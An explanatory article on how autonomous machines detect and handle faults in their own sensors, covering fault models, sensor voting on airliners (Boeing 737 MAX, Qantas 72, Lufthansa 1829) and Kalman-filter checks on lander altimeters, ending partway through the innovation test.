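# How autonomous systems handle uncertainty about their own sensors and physical wear

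## How a machine can be uncertain about itself

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless car, a planetary lander or a warehouse robot, that measures its surroundings, computes what to do and does it with little or no human direction. Sensors take the measurements, and actuators, such as motors, brakes, thrusters and valves, carry out the commands. Nearly everything the machine computes about the world depends on parts that age, get dirty, work loose and break. If its control program is written as though those parts were perfect, a sensor fault will lead the machine to compute something false about its surroundings.

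Engineers of autonomous systems deal with two kinds of uncertainty. External uncertainty is about the world outside the machine, such as the terrain, the weather or what other road users will do. Internal uncertainty is about the condition of the machine's own sensors, actuators, power supply or computers. For a robot vacuum cleaner, external uncertainty includes whether somebody has left a shoe in the hallway, and internal uncertainty includes whether hair has wound round the left axle, making the wheel turn less than the motor command implies. External and internal problems can have the same effect on a measurement. If the robot takes ten seconds longer than usual to cross the hallway, the delay alone is not enough to determine whether the cause is a new rug or the clogged axle.

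In *Integrating Self-Health Awareness in Autonomous Systems*, Reichard (2002) made the same distinction for unmanned vehicles, between knowledge of the vehicle's own health and capability and knowledge of outside resources and threats. He observed that research had traditionally focused on representing the outside. He argued that vehicles also need to represent their own health, because damage that a crew would repair can cause the loss of a vehicle with nobody aboard. In his simulation, two underwater vehicles shared a search. When the power system of one began to lose capacity, their control programs exchanged a short message about health, and the other vehicle took over part of its area.

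### Chance and ignorance

An older division separates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and can be reduced by more measurement or a better model. Either type can be internal or external. Electrical noise in a distance sensor is internal and aleatoric, while an unmeasured offset in the same sensor is internal and epistemic, because checking the sensor against a tape measure would remove the uncertainty. Gusts of wind are external and aleatoric, and a missing map is external and epistemic. Two published classifications, Fraunhofer's *Uncertainty in autonomous systems, part 1* and Simula's *UncerTax*, treat the place where uncertainty arises and its type as separate dimensions.

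An engineer's choice of model also affects whether a doubt counts as chance or ignorance. Gansch and Adee (2020), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, illustrate this with a universe of two planets. Newton's equations predict the planets' positions exactly, while a table of how often each planet appears in each region of space gives only probabilities. Gansch and Adee then add a third planet that neither model includes. They call this ontological uncertainty, which means the modeller has overlooked the existence of something relevant. In a machine's own hardware, the equivalent is a type of failure that no engineer had listed.

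Software researchers use the word "internal" for more than physical wear. UncerTax, which comes from work on self-adaptive robots (robots whose software reconfigures itself in operation), gives hardware wear as its example of an internal source of uncertainty, but it also classifies machine-learning components, software updates and inaccurate model parameters as internal. It treats sensor noise as external. In that literature, "internal uncertainty" can mean uncertainty in the software's models and decisions, even when no part is worn.

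### The ways a sensor goes wrong

A single equation is enough to describe most sensor trouble:

y = h(x) + f + v

Here x is the true state, such as a robot's distance from a wall and its speed. The function h gives the reading that a perfect sensor would produce in that state. The noise v is the small random scatter of a healthy sensor, and the fault f is any error beyond that scatter, so f is zero while the sensor meets its specification. Of these quantities, the control program receives only the reading y. In *SoK*, a review of fault tolerance, Bulusu (2025) writes the measurement more generally as a function of state and disturbance together. Separating f makes it easier to see what the program has to find out.

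The common faults differ in the shape that f takes. The table uses a distance sensor that faces a wall 2.00 m away.

| Fault | What the sensor does | The fault term |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Reads 5 cm too long at every distance | f is a constant |
| Drift | Gains another centimetre of error each month | f changes slowly with time |
| Scale error | Reads 2% too long: 4 cm at 2 m, 20 cm at 10 m | f = k·h(x), with k = 0.02 |
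| Stuck value | Reads 2.00 m wherever the robot goes | f cancels h(x) and v and leaves a constant |
| Added noise | Scatters by 10 cm where it used to scatter by 1 cm | f is random, with a large spread |
| Dropout | Sends nothing | There is no y, and so no equation, for that moment |
| Blockage | Measures the distance to a strip of tape over its own window | f cancels most or all of h(x) |
| Misalignment | Points 10° to one side after a knock and reads 2.03 m | f is the difference between the new line of sight and the intended one |

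Bulusu distinguishes between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a deviation in a signal, an error is the resulting deviation in the estimated state, and a failure occurs when errors grow until they break a safety or mission requirement. A fault may persist for months without becoming a failure. Drift is the typical case, because the bias accumulates slowly and the first visible sign may be a controller that has run out of range or begun to oscillate. Actuators need a similar term for the difference between the command and the action, because worn motors deliver less torque than commanded, valves stick, and slack between gears creates a dead zone where small commands produce no movement.

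### One reading, two explanations

Suppose the robot's map puts the wall at 2.00 m and the sensor reads 1.80 m. Somebody may have pushed a flat crate against the wall, in which case x has changed and f is zero. Or the sensor may have acquired an offset, in which case x is unchanged and f is −0.20 m. Even without noise, the equation has two unknowns, and there is only one reading to solve them with. Apart from absurd values, such as a negative distance, any reading could come from a healthy sensor in some possible room. A cleverer filter or a larger neural network cannot solve this, because one reading does not contain enough information to separate the two cases. A program can weigh prior odds, since crates turn up in warehouses more often than sensors develop 20 cm offsets, but a guess made this way will be wrong exactly when the sensor has failed.

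With a second identical sensor, the program can detect a fault by comparing the readings. Suppose the first sensor reads 2.00 m and the second reads 1.80 m. Subtracting one reading from the other cancels the true distance, leaving the difference between the two sensors' faults plus a little noise. A gap of 20 cm is far too large to be noise, so at least one sensor is wrong. The program still cannot determine which, because the data are equally consistent with a wall at 2.00 m and a second sensor that reads short, or a wall at 1.80 m and a first sensor that reads long.

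If three sensors measure the same distance and read 2.00, 2.00 and 1.80 m, the third is faulty, provided that no more than one of them is bad. Airliners apply voting rules based on this reasoning to their angle-of-attack sensors. The rules fail if two sensors have the same manufacturing defect, because both give the same wrong value and outvote the good one. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent components fail in the same way.

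A machine can also check a sensor without a second copy, by comparing its reading with a value computed from different sensors and a physical model. This is called analytical redundancy, and the difference between the actual and expected readings is called the residual. Landers and delivery drones test the residual when they decide whether to accept an altimeter reading. If the robot drives towards the wall until its wheel counters register 1.00 m of travel, its distance reading should also fall by 1.00 m. If the reading falls by only 0.98 m, there is a 2% discrepancy. The distance sensor might have a scale error, or the tyres might be worn, since a wheel that has lost 2% of its circumference covers 0.98 m while the counters register 1.00 m. The test can't detect a constant bias in the distance sensor, because the bias is the same at the start and the end and cancels in the subtraction. The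 faults a machine can find therefore depend on what else it measures and how it is moving.

### How many sensors are enough

The general form of this counting argument comes from research on secure state estimation, which studies how to reconstruct a system's state when an attacker has falsified some of the sensors. In *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) consider a linear system whose state follows x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), where u is the known input, and whose p sensors deliver y(t) = Cx(t) + a(t). The vector a(t) corresponds to f. Its entries can take any value for the corrupted sensors, of which there are at most s, and are zero for the rest. A system is observable if its readings over a stretch of time determine its state. Shoukry and Tabuada prove that the state can be recovered, whichever s sensors are corrupted, if and only if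 the system stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed.

The factor of two arises because the proof compares two possible explanations of the same record of readings. Each explanation consists of a state and a list of at most s corrupted sensors. A sensor on neither list is correct under both explanations, so it must give identical readings in both states. The two lists together hold at most 2s sensors. If the sensors that remain after removing any 2s are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same. Conversely, if removing some group of 2s sensors leaves two different states that the remaining sensors can't distinguish, then s corrupted sensors can make the true state ambiguous. One explanation takes the first state and attributes every discrepancy to one half of the group, while the other takes the second state and attributes the discrepancies to the other half.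 Both explanations fit the readings, so no calculation can determine which state is correct.

The condition gives the expected result for the range sensors. With three copies and one possible fault, removing any two leaves one, which still measures the distance. With two copies, nothing is left. If one of the competing explanations contains no fault, the same argument gives the condition for detecting a fault without correcting it. The system must stay observable after the removal of any s sensors, which two copies satisfy for s = 1. Shoukry and Tabuada also point out that no design can guarantee correct recovery once half or more of the sensors are corrupt. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) relates the recovery condition to coding theory, where a code can repair s wrong symbols only if any two valid messages differ in at least 2s + 1 places,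 which involves the same doubling.

The assumptions are strong. The designer must know A, B, C and every input exactly, and have an upper bound on s. The good sensors must have no noise, and the set of corruptible sensors must not change over time. With noise, the state can no longer be recovered exactly, and a small fault can be indistinguishable from the noise. Checking the condition is also laborious because it involves every choice of 2s sensors, which for 20 sensors and three faults means 38,760 combinations. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) proves a matching condition for systems in which actuators are corrupt as well, again doubling the numbers of corrupt sensors and actuators. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) defines the same kind of observability for nonlinear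 systems.

Faults caused by wear and dirt are mostly easier to handle than the attacks the theorem allows for, because they have recognisable patterns. Two sensors are too few for the theorem's worst case, but if one of two range sensors has repeated the same digits for an hour while the robot drove about, the robot can tell which one is stuck. However, the theorem assumes that at most s sensors are faulty, and natural causes can exceed that limit. Frost, for example, can affect every sensor on one side of a vehicle at once.

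### Glare, fog and dirt

Low sun, fog and mud on a lens are hard to classify as internal or external, because something outside the machine removes information from a sensor that may be working perfectly. In the equation, the reading stops depending on x, so the camera produces the same white or grey image whatever is in the road. Fog is part of the world, and a camera with a clean lens shows it accurately, while mud is on the instrument. Glare is both, because the sun is outside the machine but the haze it causes over the image forms in the optics, and a scratched lens makes it worse.

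In all these cases, the control program must first estimate how much the sensor can still detect, which is uncertainty about the machine itself. That is a reason to class dirt and glare as degradation, a partial and in these cases temporary loss of a component's performance, and to treat fog as both a source of external uncertainty and a limit on the sensor's useful range. The remedy still depends on the cause. A washer jet clears mud, a bend in the road may end the glare, fog leaves little to do except slow down, and a scratched lens needs a mechanic. The visibility detectors in Tesla and Zoox vehicles deal with conditions on the border between sensor degradation and external uncertainty.

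Safety standards for road vehicles divide these problems by whether a part has malfunctioned, rather than by whether the cause lies inside or outside the vehicle. According to Gansch and Adee, of the car supplier Bosch, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, meaning departures from a well-defined specification, while ISO 21448 (which they cite in its earlier form, ISO/PAS 21448) covers insufficient performance without a malfunction. On that reading, a camera with a broken chip falls under ISO 26262, and a working camera blinded by low sun falls under ISO 21448.

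Gradual wear is hard to classify as either a malfunction or a limitation of the design. A scratched lens is a malfunction if the specification states how clear the lens must be and the lens no longer meets it. If the specification has no such requirement, the same scratch looks more like a limitation of the design. Gansch and Adee note that nobody can write a complete specification of function for a complex autonomous system. This is plausible for a neural network that detects pedestrians, because no document lists the right output for every possible image. When a slightly hazy lens and a network together miss somebody at dusk, each may well be within its own specification.

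### A worsening lens in improving weather

A shortage of sensors can hide a fault, and so can a change in conditions over time. Borth, Tiemann and Barbini (2026), in *Meets Expectations*, a conference paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, give the example of a car whose camera lens deteriorates just as the weather improves with the season. Suppose, using invented figures, that a healthy camera detects 95% of pedestrians at a certain distance in dry weather and 85% in rain. In November it rains half the time, so the overall rate is 90%. By May it rains a tenth of the time, and a healthy camera would detect 94%. If scratches have meanwhile lowered its detection rate by four percentage points, it detects 90%, the same as in November. An alarm triggered by a drop in the monthly rate would not go off until autumn, when it again rains half the time and the rate falls to 86%.

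Borth and colleagues propose comparing a system's performance with what should be expected under the circumstances. In the invented example, the detection rate in dry weather alone has fallen from 95% to 91%, and this is visible in May. They make the comparison with a Bayes net, a graph of variables linked by conditional probabilities. Here it connects rain, fog, lens scratches, image contrast and noise to the detection rate. Entering evidence about one variable updates the probabilities of the others. In one worked case, the detection rate was too low, the rain was within the range the system was designed for, and inspection had ruled out heavy scratching. Using the net, they inferred that more than 53% of the incoming images fell short of the expected signal quality, which suggested a problem with the lens or the signal processing. In another case, the images had enough contrast but the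 neural network still missed people, which suggested a problem with the neural network itself.

A car on the road has no list of the pedestrians it should have detected, as the paper acknowledges. But chance effects average out over many trips, and if the number of detections then falls, "the world changed or the system is compromised". Comparing cars in a fleet helps to distinguish these causes. If one car's detections fall and those of nearby cars do not, the car is the likelier cause. If they all fall together, the cause could be the weather or a software update that they share. A quicker check uses the car's short-term memory. When the camera detects a pedestrian at 10 m, the program searches for detections of the same person at 20 m. If it repeatedly finds none, and heavy rain does not explain their absence, something is wrong. This check cannot reveal a pedestrian whom the camera never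 detects at any distance, because the search starts only after a detection.

It is hard to judge how well this works in service, because the examples rest on a driving simulator and synthetic video, and Borth and colleagues report individual inferences, not how often the diagnoses are right or how many false alarms they bring. The method also needs weather information from a source other than the suspect camera, or the reasoning is circular, and they acknowledge that some environmental influences may be unobservable or unknown. The underlying idea still seems sound. Without repair, wear only gets worse, whereas weather comes and goes, so a model that includes both has a chance of telling them apart over a year.

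### What researchers have studied

In *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026) give some measure of how much attention these problems receive. They read 186 studies, published between 2015 and 2026, of cyber-physical systems, in which computers monitor and control a physical process. Examples include autonomous vehicles, robots, power grids and factories. They sorted the uncertainty in each study into 16 categories, using every category that applied. The most common was uncertainty about whether a system meets its safety goals and specifications, which appeared in 89 studies (47.8%). Environmental uncertainty and model uncertainty came next, with 53 studies each (28.5%).

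None of the survey's 16 categories is for the condition of sensors and hardware. The subject is split between "fault, failure and reliability", with 44 studies (23.7%), and "observability", with 22 (11.8%), which also includes missing data and errors of perception models. Together they cover at most 66 studies, or about a third, because one study can belong to both. Among the remedies, the group that contains fault tolerance has 10 studies, compared with 72 for optimisation and resource management.

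These numbers probably understate the work that exists. Khan and colleagues deliberately chose mainly software-engineering venues, and their list includes no journal devoted to control theory or equipment health, the first places to look for research on failing sensors. A single author did the coding for each research question, and some counts differ slightly between parts of the survey. Still, the survey shows that the state of the hardware is a side topic in this literature, scattered across headings made for other purposes. Reichard made a similar complaint in 2002.

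### Four steps

To handle uncertainty about itself, a machine must complete four steps, and it can fail at each of them separately. First, it must detect a problem, usually because a residual has grown larger than noise explains. Second, it must identify the cause by working out whether the world or the machine has changed and, if the machine is at fault, which part is responsible. Third, it must represent the remaining uncertainty in a form the rest of the software can use, which can be a label such as "failed", a number such as "80% of normal torque", or a probability for each possible condition. Engineers call this estimate the health state. Finally, it must act by ignoring the sensor, slowing down, changing the plan, calling for maintenance or coming to a safe stop.

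Not every design takes all four. A robust controller, designed with enough margin for a range of faults, can keep a vehicle stable without identifying what has gone wrong. For small faults this may be the better choice, since a wrong diagnosis can do more harm than none. Conversely, a system can correctly detect and log a fault but keep steering by the faulty reading.

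## Voting among angle-of-attack sensors on airliners

The angle of attack is the angle between an aircraft's wing and the air flowing towards it. It differs from pitch, which is the angle between the nose and the horizon. An airliner that sinks with its nose level meets the air from slightly below, so its angle of attack is positive although its pitch is zero. Lift grows with the angle of attack up to a critical angle. Beyond that angle, the airflow separates from the wing's upper surface and the wing loses much of its lift. This is a stall, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

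Airliners measure angle of attack with vanes, small heated fins that pivot on the side of the forward fuselage. Each vane turns to align with the airflow, an encoder converts the rotation into an electrical signal, and a computer corrects this local angle to give a value for the whole aircraft.

Because a stall is dangerous, some flight computers automatically lower the nose when the measured angle of attack is too high, and pilots may briefly be unable to override them. A false high reading can therefore put an aircraft that was flying normally into a dive.

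### One vane: the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has two vanes, one on each side. Its MCAS (Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System) program tilts the horizontal tail to lower the nose at high angles of attack. In the original design, MCAS used only one vane on each flight.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard. Fortune (2018) reported that flight data showed the captain's vane reading more than 20° higher than the co-pilot's. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off only on the captain's side. According to a summary of the Indonesian investigation report, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the airline had installed a faulty sensor, and the previous flight had similar problems. That flight's crew filed an incomplete defect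 report, and nobody fixed the fault.

On 10 March 2019, the two vanes of an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began to give different readings ten seconds after the nose lifted for take-off, according to Aviation Safety Network. Four uncommanded nose-down movements followed. The crew did not recover from the last one, and the aircraft hit the ground six minutes after take-off, according to the summary of the Ethiopian investigation, EAIB's *Final Report B38M (ET-AVJ) southeast of Addis Ababa Ethiopia 10 Mar 2019* (2022). All 157 people aboard died.

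MCAS repeated its commands because the faulty vane's reading stayed high however far the nose dropped. In a real approach to a stall, lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack, so the reading falls and MCAS stops. The pilots could interrupt MCAS with the trim switches on the control column, but it moved the tail again a few seconds after they released them. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing had followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds and had not examined repeated false activations.

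The two vanes probably failed for different reasons. The NTSB, the American accident investigation board, found that the Ethiopian vane had broken off after an impact, most likely with a bird, and complained that the final report left out the board's evidence. BEA (2023), from the French equivalent, also refers to the vane breaking. The cause matters little for the design of MCAS, since any fault that produced a high reading could have started the same sequence.

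The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020 with new software that compares the readings from the two vanes. If they differ by too much, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight, because two readings can't show which vane is wrong. This is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without MCAS. The software also allows MCAS only one command each time the angle of attack rises past the limit, and keeps that command small enough for the pilots to counter by pulling on the control column.

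### How three readings become one

With three vanes, the computers can continue to use the measurement after one vane fails, but they need a rule for combining the readings and another for excluding a bad one. Suppose the computers lower the nose when the angle of attack exceeds 8°, and the vanes read 2.1°, 2.4° and 22.5°. A program that used the mean, 9.0°, would lower the nose because of one bad vane, while a program that used the median (the middle value), 2.4°, would not.

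The median of three readings is robust to one faulty vane because it always lies within the range of the two healthy readings. If the faulty reading is the highest or lowest, the median is a healthy reading. If the faulty reading is in the middle, it becomes the median but causes little error, because it lies between the two healthy readings.

The median is also a better reference for finding the faulty vane:

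| | Vane 1 | Vane 2 | Vane 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 2.1° | 2.4° | 22.5° |
| Distance from the mean (9.0°) | 6.9° | 6.6° | 13.5° |
| Distance from the median (2.4°) | 0.3° | 0° | 20.1° |

If the program's disagreement threshold is 3°, comparing each reading with the mean flags all three vanes, because the bad reading has pulled the mean away from the good ones. Comparing each reading with the median flags only the third vane.

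Computers exclude a flagged vane only if the disagreement lasts for a set time, so that a gust or a momentary electrical disturbance doesn't make them reject a good sensor. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains that the Airbus A330's flight computers compared the three values every 40 milliseconds. If one differed from the median by more than the threshold for over a second, they rejected its air-data channel for the rest of the flight without warning the crew.

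The threshold and the persistence time both involve a compromise. Healthy vanes at different places on the fuselage give different readings when the aircraft flies slightly sideways, so a tight threshold would exclude good vanes, while a loose one lets moderate errors through. A long persistence time keeps a bad reading in use for longer, unless another rule excludes it. After one exclusion, only two vanes remain, as on the MAX, so a majority vote can't settle a disagreement between them.

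### Spikes 1.2 seconds apart: Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 flying from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew suddenly pitched down while cruising at 37,000 ft. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The fault was in one of three air data inertial reference units, which process measurements from the vanes and other sensors and send them to the flight computers. The vanes themselves were working. Two minutes before the dive, this unit began mixing brief false values, or spikes, into otherwise correct data. The ATSB concluded that the unit had probably labeled values of other quantities as angles of attack. Investigators never established what triggered the mislabeling.

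A median would have removed the spikes, and the A330 used the median for most of its measurements. But the aircraft had one vane on the left of the fuselage and two close together on the right. In sideways flight, the two on the right could be wrong by the same amount, and the median would be wrong too. A similar problem had already occurred on a test flight of the related A340 in December 1991, when the two right-hand vanes were temporarily wrong and the computers rejected the correct left-hand one. Airbus redesigned the algorithm, and the new version contained the flaw that caused the Qantas accident.

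The redesigned algorithm based its working value on the average of vanes 1 and 2 and limited how fast that value could change. It still compared all three vanes with the median. If vane 1 or 2 differed from the median by more than the threshold, the computers held the last good working value for 1.2 seconds, which Airbus considered the longest time the aircraft could safely fly on an old value while manoeuvring. When the hold ended, the program had to take a new measurement before it could begin another hold. It therefore used the next average of vanes 1 and 2 without comparing it with the third vane or limiting its rate of change.

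Two spikes with the right spacing could get past these rules:

1. At the start, a spike appears in the value from vane 1. The computers hold the last good value, 2.3°.
2. The spike ends in less than a second, so the one-second rule does not exclude the channel.
3. After 1.2 seconds, the hold ends. A second spike of 50.6° is present, and the computers average it with the 2.3° from vane 2, giving about 26°.
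4. The computers treat 26° as the true angle of attack and order the nose down.

Airbus reproduced the recorded movement in simulation by letting the second spike last 0.4 seconds past the hold. Two protections acted together, one moving the elevators 4° and the other adding 6°. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots could not have changed the aircraft's pitch with their sidesticks. Averaging also made matters worse, because the computers disabled one of the two protections if the working value went above 30°. The raw spike was far above that limit, but averaging it with a healthy reading brought it down to a value the program accepted as possible.

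Each flight computer had two channels that checked each other. Because the channels sampled the data at slightly different moments, their results differed during the dive, and the first computer lost control of the elevators to another. The replacement used the same algorithm and received the same data, and it commanded a second, milder dive less than three minutes after the first. Airbus had used separate teams to write the two channels' software to avoid shared coding errors, but both teams worked from the same specification, which contained the flaw.

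Within eight days, Airbus told crews to switch off a unit that showed the associated fault. It then replaced the algorithm with one that still averages vanes 1 and 2 but has no 1.2-second hold. The new algorithm monitors each vane's data for oscillation and, if it finds any, rejects that channel for the rest of the flight. Qantas's A330 fleet had an interim version by November 2009. The manufacturer of the data units also improved their self-tests, after finding that a more thorough check of outgoing data slowed some high-frequency tasks.

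Qantas 72 exposed a weakness in the transition from the hold back to normal operation. The ATSB thought the designers could probably have found it by systematically trying every kind of input in each mode and at each change of mode. The accident is not a general argument against voting, however. The A330 and A340 had flown more than 28 million hours by the end of 2009, and this was the only known case in which false data from one unit had pushed the nose down. In 2006 the same unit had produced spikes over a 30-minute period with no reported effect on the flight path.

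### Two frozen vanes: Lufthansa 1829

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 took off from Bilbao in the rain with 109 people aboard. Eight minutes later, as it climbed through about 19,500 ft in air at −35 °C, two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze in place. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) from the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, the flight recorder showed a constant 4.2° from vane 1 and, a minute later, a constant 4.6° from vane 2. Airbus's analysis, included in the report, gives the frozen value as 4.5°. The vanes stayed stuck for about an hour and a half.

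The frozen readings caused no trouble at first, because 4.5° was a normal angle for the climb. They became dangerous as the aircraft flew faster, because the angle at which the computers intervene depends on the Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. Airbus' *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* (2023) explains that at high altitude a large aircraft begins to shake as its angle of attack increases, and that the angle at which the shaking becomes unacceptable falls as the Mach number rises. The computers lower their limit to match. A healthy vane's reading normally stays below the limit because it falls too, since a faster aircraft needs a smaller angle to produce the same lift. The frozen readings stayed at 4.5° while the limit fell to that angle.

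At Mach 0.675 the limit was 4.2°. The autopilot was still engaged, so the protection would not act until the reading was 1° above the limit. The captain saw the stall-protection band on his display rising unusually fast. The co-pilot reduced the rate of climb to let the aircraft gain speed, then switched off the autopilot to lower the nose a little. This removed the 1° margin. The reading was 0.3° above the limit, so the protection activated at once and pushed the nose down.

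This protection was designed to move the elevators until the measured angle matched the limit. Because the measured angle could not change, lowering the nose could not bring it to the limit. Any increase in speed lowered the limit further and widened the gap. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 ft per minute, even though the co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back. The captain took over, pulled it fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 ft, about 4,000 ft below where the dive had started. To stay level, he had to keep the stick more than halfway back. Airbus later warned that in a similar case even full back stick might not stop the descent.

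The timings in the report suggest that the vote among the vanes did not start the dive, although people often describe this incident as two frozen vanes outvoting a sound one. Unless the computers had rejected vane 1 or vane 2, they calculated only with those two and used vane 3 solely for checking. The dive began when the co-pilot switched off the autopilot at 08:03:52. The vote failed to prevent it, and about a minute later, at 08:04:54, the computers rejected vane 3, the only correct source.

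The report states that the A321's computers compared each vane's reading with the mean of all three. If two vanes are stuck at the same value and the healthy vane differs from them by d, the mean lies d/3 from the stuck pair and 2d/3 from the healthy vane. The healthy vane was therefore bound to cross any threshold first. Using the median would have widened the gap, because the median would have been the stuck value, leaving the healthy vane d away and the other two at zero.

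The crew took almost an hour to remove the protection, and relied on Lufthansa technicians on the ground for the diagnosis. The technicians had received the three vane readings automatically and exchanged text messages with the crew. The crew first switched off the air-data channel of vane 3, the working vane, and nothing changed. At 08:52 a technician suggested that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen, and at 08:59 the crew switched off channel 2. Since the computers had already rejected channel 3, only channel 1 was left, and the flight control system reverted to a reduced mode without the protection. The aircraft then flew normally and landed safely in Munich.

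The manufacturer's first remedy, in December 2014, worked the same way. If the symptoms appeared, crews were to switch off two of the three channels, which disabled the protection. The European Aviation Safety Agency made this procedure mandatory a day later, and Airbus described it as provisional. Crews don't need to know which vanes are frozen, because the procedure is meant to disable the protection rather than restore a correct measurement. When BFU and the manufacturer later examined the three vanes, they found no dirt, damage or defect that would explain the blockage.

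Two vanes had also frozen together six years earlier, on an Airbus A320 that crashed off Perpignan in southern France in November 2008. Water had entered the aircraft's vanes during a rinse three days before the flight. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the water froze at about 32,000 ft and vanes 1 and 2 stopped moving.

### When agreement is evidence

Voting relies on the assumption that two sensors will rarely fail at once. The usual calculation multiplies their individual failure probabilities, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a vane fails once in 100,000 flight hours. The chance that two particular vanes both fail in the same hour is then one in ten billion. But if one failure in every hundred has a cause that affects both vanes, such as water left over from cleaning, the chance rises to about one in ten million, a thousand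 times greater. Improving the individual vanes then helps less than one might expect, because the shared cause accounts for nearly all double failures.

Airbus made such an estimate for the A330 and A340. Its engineers knew that two channels with similar errors could mislead the computers, and they calculated the probability at less than one in a billion per flight hour. They had identified the same scenario earlier for the A320 family, which includes the A321. The ATSB reports that the estimate rested on failure analyses by the manufacturers of the air data units, which seem unlikely to have covered rainwater freezing inside a vane. One incident can't prove that the figure was wrong, but the A320 family has had two such failures in six years, and both had a common cause.

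Shared causes also make faulty sensors agree. Suppose a stuck vane can stop anywhere in a 40° range and the program accepts differences of up to 2°. Two vanes that stick independently will agree only about one time in ten, so agreement is fairly good evidence that both are healthy. But if cold air freezes both in the same minute of a steady climb, they'll almost certainly agree, because both were correct when they stopped. In the Lufthansa case, two vanes stopped within 0.4° of each other, so their agreement gave the computers hardly any information about whether they were healthy or frozen.

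The change in the readings over time was more informative. A working vane moves slightly all the time, while these two gave constant values through the rest of the climb, the dive and an hour of level flight. Airlines had collected data on how often individual vanes had wrongly given constant values on earlier flights. BFU received several such analyses but did not fully know their methods. A test for a constant reading works even when every vane has frozen, because it doesn't compare vanes with one another. But a working vane's reading may also be nearly constant in smooth air, so the program has to wait before classifying a vane as stuck.

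### Different sensors and computed values

The standard defense against common-mode failure is to use sensors that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. All three vanes on the Lufthansa aircraft had the same part number. A vane from another manufacturer might respond differently to trapped water, and a probe that derives the angle from air pressure at several small holes would have no pivot to freeze, although ice or insects could block the holes. An airline with mixed sensors has to stock and maintain more kinds of parts, and the manufacturer has to certify each one. Different types also disagree more when they're working properly, so the threshold has to be wider, and small faults are more likely to go undetected.

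A computer can also calculate the angle of attack without a vane, which is a case of analytical redundancy. With the wings level and no vertical wind, the angle of attack is the pitch angle minus the flight path angle. When the Lufthansa captain took over, the aircraft was pitched 3.5° below the horizon and descending at 4,000 ft per minute. At about Mach 0.7, that descent rate corresponds to a path roughly 5.5° below the horizon, so the true angle of attack was about −3.5° + 5.5° = 2°, while the frozen vanes gave 4.5°.

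A discrepancy of 2.5° is suspicious but does not immediately prove that a vane is faulty. At that speed, a vertical wind of 10 metres per second changes the angle by about 2.7°, so a program that reacted to every such difference would reject healthy vanes in rough air. Over several minutes, most gusts would average out, but a frozen vane's error would remain. The Qantas spikes would have been far easier to reject, since an angle of attack of 50° is implausible for an aircraft cruising with its nose almost level.

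The ATSB lists a comparison between pitch and angle of attack among the features that would have prevented the Qantas accident or reduced its effect. It adds that designers must weigh such features against processing time, complexity and the risk of introducing new errors. That risk is real, since the hold that failed on Qantas 72 was itself part of a repair. A computed angle is also affected by faults in its inputs. The calculation above needs the airspeed, which comes from pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure air pressure. These can ice up too, and the ATSB mentions several flights near large storm clouds on which iced probes gave inconsistent airspeeds. If the same weather can disable both the vanes and the probes, a check of one against the other is only partly independent.

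For the MAX 10, the largest version of the MAX, Boeing is developing a system that computes angle of attack from other sensors, as a third source alongside the two vanes. A US law of December 2022 requires airlines to retrofit the system to MAX aircraft already in service within three years of the MAX 10's certification. At the start of 2026, the FAA had not yet certified the MAX 10.

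## Checking altimeter readings on landers and delivery drones

An airliner can carry three angle-of-attack vanes and use the middle reading. A planetary lander has little mass to spare and may have only one instrument that measures its height above the ground. Its software can still check that instrument against the height predicted from the lander's last known height and speed and the accelerations it has measured since. The standard way to combine a prediction with a measurement is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. Most drones and spacecraft use some version of it.

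### Predict, compare, correct

For each quantity it estimates, a Kalman filter stores a value and a variance, which is the square of the typical error. In the simplest case, a lander's filter estimates only altitude and repeats three steps:

1. **Predict.** The filter takes its last altitude estimate and subtracts the distance the lander should have descended since then. It also increases the variance, because the speed is uncertain too. The predicted variance is P.
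2. **Compare.** The filter subtracts the predicted altitude from the altimeter reading. The difference is the innovation, which is the Kalman filter's term for a residual.
3. **Correct.** The filter moves its prediction towards the reading by a fraction K of the innovation. This fraction is K = P / (P + R), where R is the variance of the altimeter's noise. The variance then falls to (1 − K)P.

In an example with invented numbers, the filter predicts an altitude of 2,000 m with a typical error of 50 m, so P is 2,500. The altimeter has a typical error of 10 m, so R is 100. It reads 2,080 m, which makes the innovation 80 m. K is 2,500 / 2,600, or 0.96, and the corrected estimate is 2,077 m. The estimate is close to the reading because the altimeter is much more accurate than the prediction. The estimate's typical error falls from 50 m to about 10 m.

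Real filters estimate position, speed, attitude (the direction the vehicle points) and some sensor offsets together. P and R become matrices, but the three steps are the same.

### The innovation test

The filter can also calculate how large the innovation should be. If the errors of the prediction and the altimeter are independent, their variances add up to the innovation variance, S = P + R. In the example, S is 2,600, so a typical innovation is about 51 m. The usual test divides the square of the innovation by S:

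score = innovation² / S

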